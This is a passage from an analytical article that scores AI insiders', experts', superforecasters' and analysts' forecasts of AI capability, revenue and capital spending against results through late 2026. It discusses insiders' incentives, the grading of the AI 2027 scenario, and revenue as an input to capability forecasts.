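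The incentive depends on when a person can sell. An employee who can sell next week gains from even a brief burst of enthusiasm. Anthropic's founders, who must hold most of their shares for up to a year, gain little from a promise that fails within months, but they can still gain from one about 2028 or 2030.

Some insiders have risked their own money to criticise their employers. When Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast dates are right.

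The September 2026 calls for a slowdown are harder to interpret. Amodei was about to sell shares to the public, and a chief executive who cared only about the price would have little reason to ask for slower development. But a warning that AI might soon take over the internet also advertises the technology's power. And he asked the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing alone and could protect it from faster rivals. WGCU notes that sceptics have criticised him for developing AI quickly despite his own warnings. His essay is therefore better evidence that he takes the risks seriously than that his predicted dates are right.

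Charitable pledges also weaken the simplest version of the incentive objection. Anthropic has a special class of voting shares for employees, and Mowshowitz finds that it allocates them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged most of her shares would keep little of the gain from a higher price, though she may still want one because the causes she supports would receive more.

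## Forecasts of AI progress, revenue and spending scored against results

If insiders gain from optimism, the events they forecast should tend to happen later than predicted. Enough of their forecasts have now passed their deadlines to check this and to compare them with forecasts by independent experts, superforecasters and financial analysts.

### Thirteen forecasts and their results

The table includes forecasts made since 2024 that had a deadline, an outcome outsiders could check and a published result by 3 December 2026. It also includes forecasts for the end of 2026 if this year's figures already show whether they are on track. Each group has at most two forecasts in the table, one that was too high and one that was too low if it made both kinds of error. "Too high" means that the forecaster expected more progress, revenue or spending than occurred.

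Two of the rows come from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. Two more come from a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Probably in 2025 | Mostly false | Too high |
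| Amodei, March 2025 | Share of code written by AI | 90% within six months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too high |
| Anthropic, plan for 2026 | Its yearly growth | Tenfold | About 80-fold, annualised, in the first quarter | Too low |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Its run rate | About $60 billion | About $50 billion | Too high |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, January 2026 | Their capex in 2026 | About $640 billion | $720–740 billion planned by October | Too low |
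| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading laboratory's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Too low |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
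| Expert panel, late 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Probably too low |
| Financial analysts, late 2025 | Yearly growth in hyperscaler capex by the end of 2026 | 25% | 84% in the third quarter | Too low |
| Financial analysts, November 2026 | Nvidia's revenue, August–October 2026 | $108.9 billion | $115.8 billion | Too low |

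Five forecasts were too high and eight were too low. Both insider forecasts of capability were too high, and every outsider forecast of revenue or spending was too low.

### Benchmark forecasts

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too high on only one of five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents might have been expected to overestimate progress more often, since half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too low on a test of computer use (60% against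 72.6%) and on a set of cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against 82%).

Some of this accuracy was easier to achieve than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering, so forecasters who knew about it had less of the year's progress left to predict.

People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This is partly because forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most jobs, since they differ on how much a benchmark score means. A good record over one year therefore helps little in choosing between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2050.

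The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did worse. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

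The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented under the institute's article that the score comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Solving five of 15 is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The website also changes its problems over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set. The experts were still wrong, since the question depends on the best score any model achieves, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how badly they understand AI.

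In the spring of 2026 the institute asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It was then 1.5 hours, and the panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months left in the year, 84% of the predicted increase had already occurred.

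This was partly a failure to notice something that had already happened. Although METR's measurement was new, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the panel began answering on 20 April, and had been using it internally since February, according to the AI Futures Project.

The institute had seen the same tendency before, in a four-month tournament it ran in 2022. Rose Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, even though the superforecasters had a good record on other subjects.

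### What laboratory heads predicted

Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects such statements, rates this one "mostly false" but notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. AI was already better than most people at some tasks but failed at others that a child could do.

Amodei made a more specific forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. His forecast was therefore at least eight months too early even for Anthropic, which probably uses Claude more than most companies do. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone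 who dismissed his forecast and expected 20% would have been further off.

The share of code that AI writes is also a weaker measure of progress than it seems. If AI did 80% of programmers' work instantly, they would finish five times as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, but Kokotajlo's own estimate is only twofold. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Programmers evidently spend much of their time on work other than typing code, such as deciding what to build and checking the result.

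In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected, even as Meta was spending at least $135 billion in 2026, largely on the assumption that AI will be useful. He gave no figure that could be scored against results.

A more important insider forecast will reach its deadline within months. Anthropic predicted powerful AI, in roughly Amodei's sense of the term, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. Redwood is an AI safety organisation whose researchers take short timelines seriously, so its doubts do not come from general scepticism about AI. The article also credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better.

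### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors described how AI would develop month by month, rather than predicting only a date as most forecasters do, so they could check early whether events were keeping up. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

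The grading assigns each prediction a pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading laboratory's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took six months instead of two, a pace of about one third. The scenario also predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 percentage points by mid-2025. It rose by 2.5, a pace of about one fifth. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

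The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65% comes from averaging within categories such as revenue and benchmarks, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The authors rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct measure of progress.

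The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the speed implied by the forecast's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown on its published graph, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the graph would reasonably count the forecast as a miss.

By the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as its central figure. Part of the increase may come from its decision to stop grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had gone badly.

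The lowest score, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point in 2025. If AI was helping less then than they thought when they wrote the scenario, the actual speed-up can be far behind the predicted one even if it has since grown quickly.

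The scenario's qualitative predictions also had a mixed record. It correctly predicted that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. It put the leading American laboratory three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated the real lead at two months at most. Its prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026 had not come true. Its largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI.

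A scenario can also differ slightly from its writers' forecasts. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate, and says he chose it because he distrusted the new model for reasons he could not specify.

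The forecasters' timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened in early 2026, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported, and again in November. If the forecasters had always overestimated the speed of AI progress, their dates would have kept moving later.

In the scenario, the leading laboratory reaches annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, and its fully diluted value on 3 December was about $2.2 trillion. Both predictions were close, though they looked extreme in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

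### Anthropic's growth and two accounts of OpenAI's revenue

The AI Digest survey's largest error was on revenue. Its median forecaster expected the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's growth rate to the true figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold, while many forecasters who explained their reasoning expected it to double or triple.

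Anthropic underestimated its own growth too. It had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue roughly tripled in three months, since tripling every quarter gives 81-fold growth in a year. Tenfold annual growth would have raised it by 78% over the quarter.

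The plan for tenfold growth may prove accurate over the full year. Anthropic began 2026 with a run rate of about $10 billion, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cites sources who expected $100 billion by the end of the year. That is far from certain, because growth slowed after July, when the run rate had already passed $65 billion. Shares in a company like this are hard to value partly because a single quarter can change whether a tenfold plan looks too low or too high.

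Two published figures for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue differ by about $20 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it was close to $70 billion, after sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion.

Reports also conflict on where the higher figure came from. According to Reuters, OpenAI had indicated to investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, and gave the lower figure at a separate event. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says that investors calculated the higher figure themselves. They started from $40 billion in August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and applied that growth to get nearly $70 billion.

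Both accounts, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026), attribute the gap to attempts to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon and Google make on its behalf, and OpenAI does not count such sales. Anthropic made about half of its 2025 revenue through them, so counting them could plausibly add $20 billion to OpenAI's figure.

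But the figures are still hard to reconcile. If revenue grew by 70% to $50 billion, it must have started at about $29 billion, yet Bloomberg had reported more than $40 billion in August. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or $27 billion annualized. That annualized figure had to grow 1.9-fold in about four months to reach $50 billion by September, or 2.6-fold to reach $70 billion. The lower figure is easier to believe, although Anthropic had grown faster than either of these rates earlier in the year.

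The table scores OpenAI against its own target. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had missed that target by almost 20%, which, with a run rate of $50 billion, implies a target of about $60 billion. OpenAI would have beaten that on the September figure, but the two are comparable only if both include cloud sales, and the company probably set the target on its usual, narrower basis. Any score for OpenAI's forecasts is provisional until it publishes audited accounts.

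### Analysts' record on capex and Nvidia

Analysts underestimated hyperscalers' capital spending in both 2024 and 2025, according to Goldman Sachs. They then underestimated it again. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending was 75% higher than a year earlier, and analysts expected this growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026.

Growth rose instead. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. Their plans imply a similar amount in the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter growth would drop to 25% only if they had spent about $170 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, but they had spent only about $114 billion in the quarter before that.

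Forecasts for whole years were no better. In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts expected capex to rise by a little more than $80 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). The increase now looks likely to exceed $300 billion. In January 2026, the consensus forecast was for spending to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The largest companies spent about $380 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. For that forecast to be right, spending would have to fall by almost half in 2027.

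The companies' managers also underestimated spending, but by less. In January 2026 the four companies' plans added up to about $640 billion, and by October they had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Analysts rely heavily on such plans, so the two errors are not independent. The plans also depend on what suppliers can deliver. In October Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity were late.

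Analysts who underestimated capex did not necessarily undervalue AI companies, because the more the companies spend, the more profit they need. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, calculated in January that the big technology companies would need yearly profits of more than $1 trillion to keep earning their usual returns on the spending then expected. That is more than twice the profit analysts forecast for 2026. In their latest quarter, Oracle and the four companies above together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

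The totals also measure AI investment imperfectly. Goldman Sachs (2026) points out that they include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, and leave out private companies and most firms outside the United States. Its broader estimate of global AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion.

Analysts were much closer on Nvidia's revenue, but they were forecasting over a much shorter period. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* puts their forecast at $108.9 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia reported 6% more. Nvidia publishes its own forecast at the start of each quarter, and most analysts stay close to it, so a small miss on a quarter that has already ended shows little about whether they could have predicted a year earlier that Nvidia's revenue would double.

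Nvidia has also taken a large financial risk on its own forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, mostly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory chips in the latest quarter. About $203 billion of this falls in the financial year that ends in January 2028. If demand weakens before then, Nvidia will own components it can't easily sell.

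Analysts again expect growth in AI capex to slow. In November the bank UBS forecast AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Growth would fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, much the same pattern as in the earlier forecasts that proved too low. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so a slowdown must come eventually. UBS says slower revenue growth at the laboratories would be a warning, and Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's missed target are early hints of such slowing. However, PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budgets.

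### Revenue as an input to capability forecasts

Revenue has grown so steadily with AI's abilities that the AI Futures Project now uses it to predict when AI will be able to replace human programmers. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading laboratory's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = revenue today × 10^(points gained / 15).

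The forecasters guess how much revenue a laboratory would have when its AI could first replace its programmers. The formula converts that revenue into a score on the index. The project's model of computing power and research then estimates when AI will reach that score.

Suppose the leading laboratory takes in $65 billion a year and needs to reach $1 trillion. Its revenue would have to grow 15-fold, which corresponds to about 18 more points on the index. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so AI would gain those points in 14 months. The project expects revenue growth to slow and assumes that revenue will multiply by five to seven each year. At sixfold growth, the laboratory would need 18 months to reach $1 trillion.

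The forecast depends much more on future growth than on the guessed amount or any one revenue figure. If the right amount is $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion, reaching it would take only about seven months longer at sixfold annual growth. The disagreement over whether OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion would shift the date by about ten weeks. But if growth slowed to twofold a year, the wait for $1 trillion would lengthen from 18 months to almost four years.

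Revenue could stop tracking ability for several reasons. A laboratory can earn more without improving its models by moving computing power from research to serving customers. It can earn less from better models if rivals cut their prices or if it runs short of computing power, as Anthropic did in the third quarter while its models were improving unusually fast. If it withholds its best model for safety reasons, its revenue reflects only the weaker models on sale. The project acknowledges that its formula leaves out the split of computing power between research and customers and the profit margins on serving customers, and that revenue might not keep growing exponentially with ability.

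For these reasons it gives more weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Extrapolating revenue, time horizons and this speed-up gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

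Using revenue also makes the forecasts less independent of share prices. If Anthropic reports a good quarter, investors pay more for its shares and the revenue method gives an earlier date. Both would happen even if the company had only raised its prices.

### A crowd that moved against the evidence

Large groups of forecasters can also push back their predicted dates while the technology improves. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus crowd moved its date for "weakly general" AI later, to August 2028. Over the same months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising, and the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines.

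Part of the shift may come simply from time passing. Suppose forecasters think the event has the same chance of happening in each year until it happens. Their median date is then always the same distance away, so if eight months pass without the event, the date moves eight months later, even if nobody has changed their mind about the pace of progress. But those months also brought better models, which should have moved the date earlier.

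The question's wording may explain more. It requires a single system to pass several specific tests, which laboratories have little reason to run. A forecaster who thinks AI is improving quickly could still expect a long wait before a system is shown to pass them all. The people answering also change over time. The shift in the forecast is therefore poor evidence that progress was disappointing. These problems are also a reason for caution about the bond study that used a similar Metaculus question to separate good AI news from bad.

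### Errors measured in months

Percentage errors are hard to compare when one quantity is a test score and another is revenue that grows several-fold a year. Measuring each error in time makes them easier to compare. For example, actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast in the AI Digest survey, but it was growing so fast that it had passed the forecast level only about five months before the deadline.

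| Forecast | How far ahead | Error in time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts on Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Less than three months | About one month too late |
| *AI 2027* on the leading laboratory's revenue | Eight months | About one month too late |
| AI Digest survey on laboratory revenue | About a year | About five months too late |
| *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | Two to three months | More than six months too early |
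| Amodei on AI-written code | Six months | At least eight months too early |
| Expert panel on a 33% score in LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | Five years | About five years too late |

Among forecasts looking up to a year ahead, every revenue forecast in this table was off by half a year or less, while both capability forecasts were too optimistic by more than that. The capability forecasts in the AI Digest survey were more accurate, so insiders and scenario writers may have done worse because they chose to make striking predictions, while survey respondents answered the questions they were given.

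Longer-range forecasts are harder to score. The expert panel's forecast for 2030 and the 2022 tournament both suggest that experts and superforecasters underestimate the pace of progress. No laboratory head has made a comparable long-range forecast that is clearly defined and has reached its deadline, so insiders and superforecasters cannot yet be compared fairly over five years or more.

Thirteen forecasts are also too few to establish a general bias. If each were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight of the 13 would be too low 29% of the time. The forecasts are not independent, because six of the eight low ones concern the laboratories' growth or the spending on data centres and chips that goes with it. All 13 also date from the same boom, when simply predicting more revenue and spending than the consensus would have looked like good judgment.
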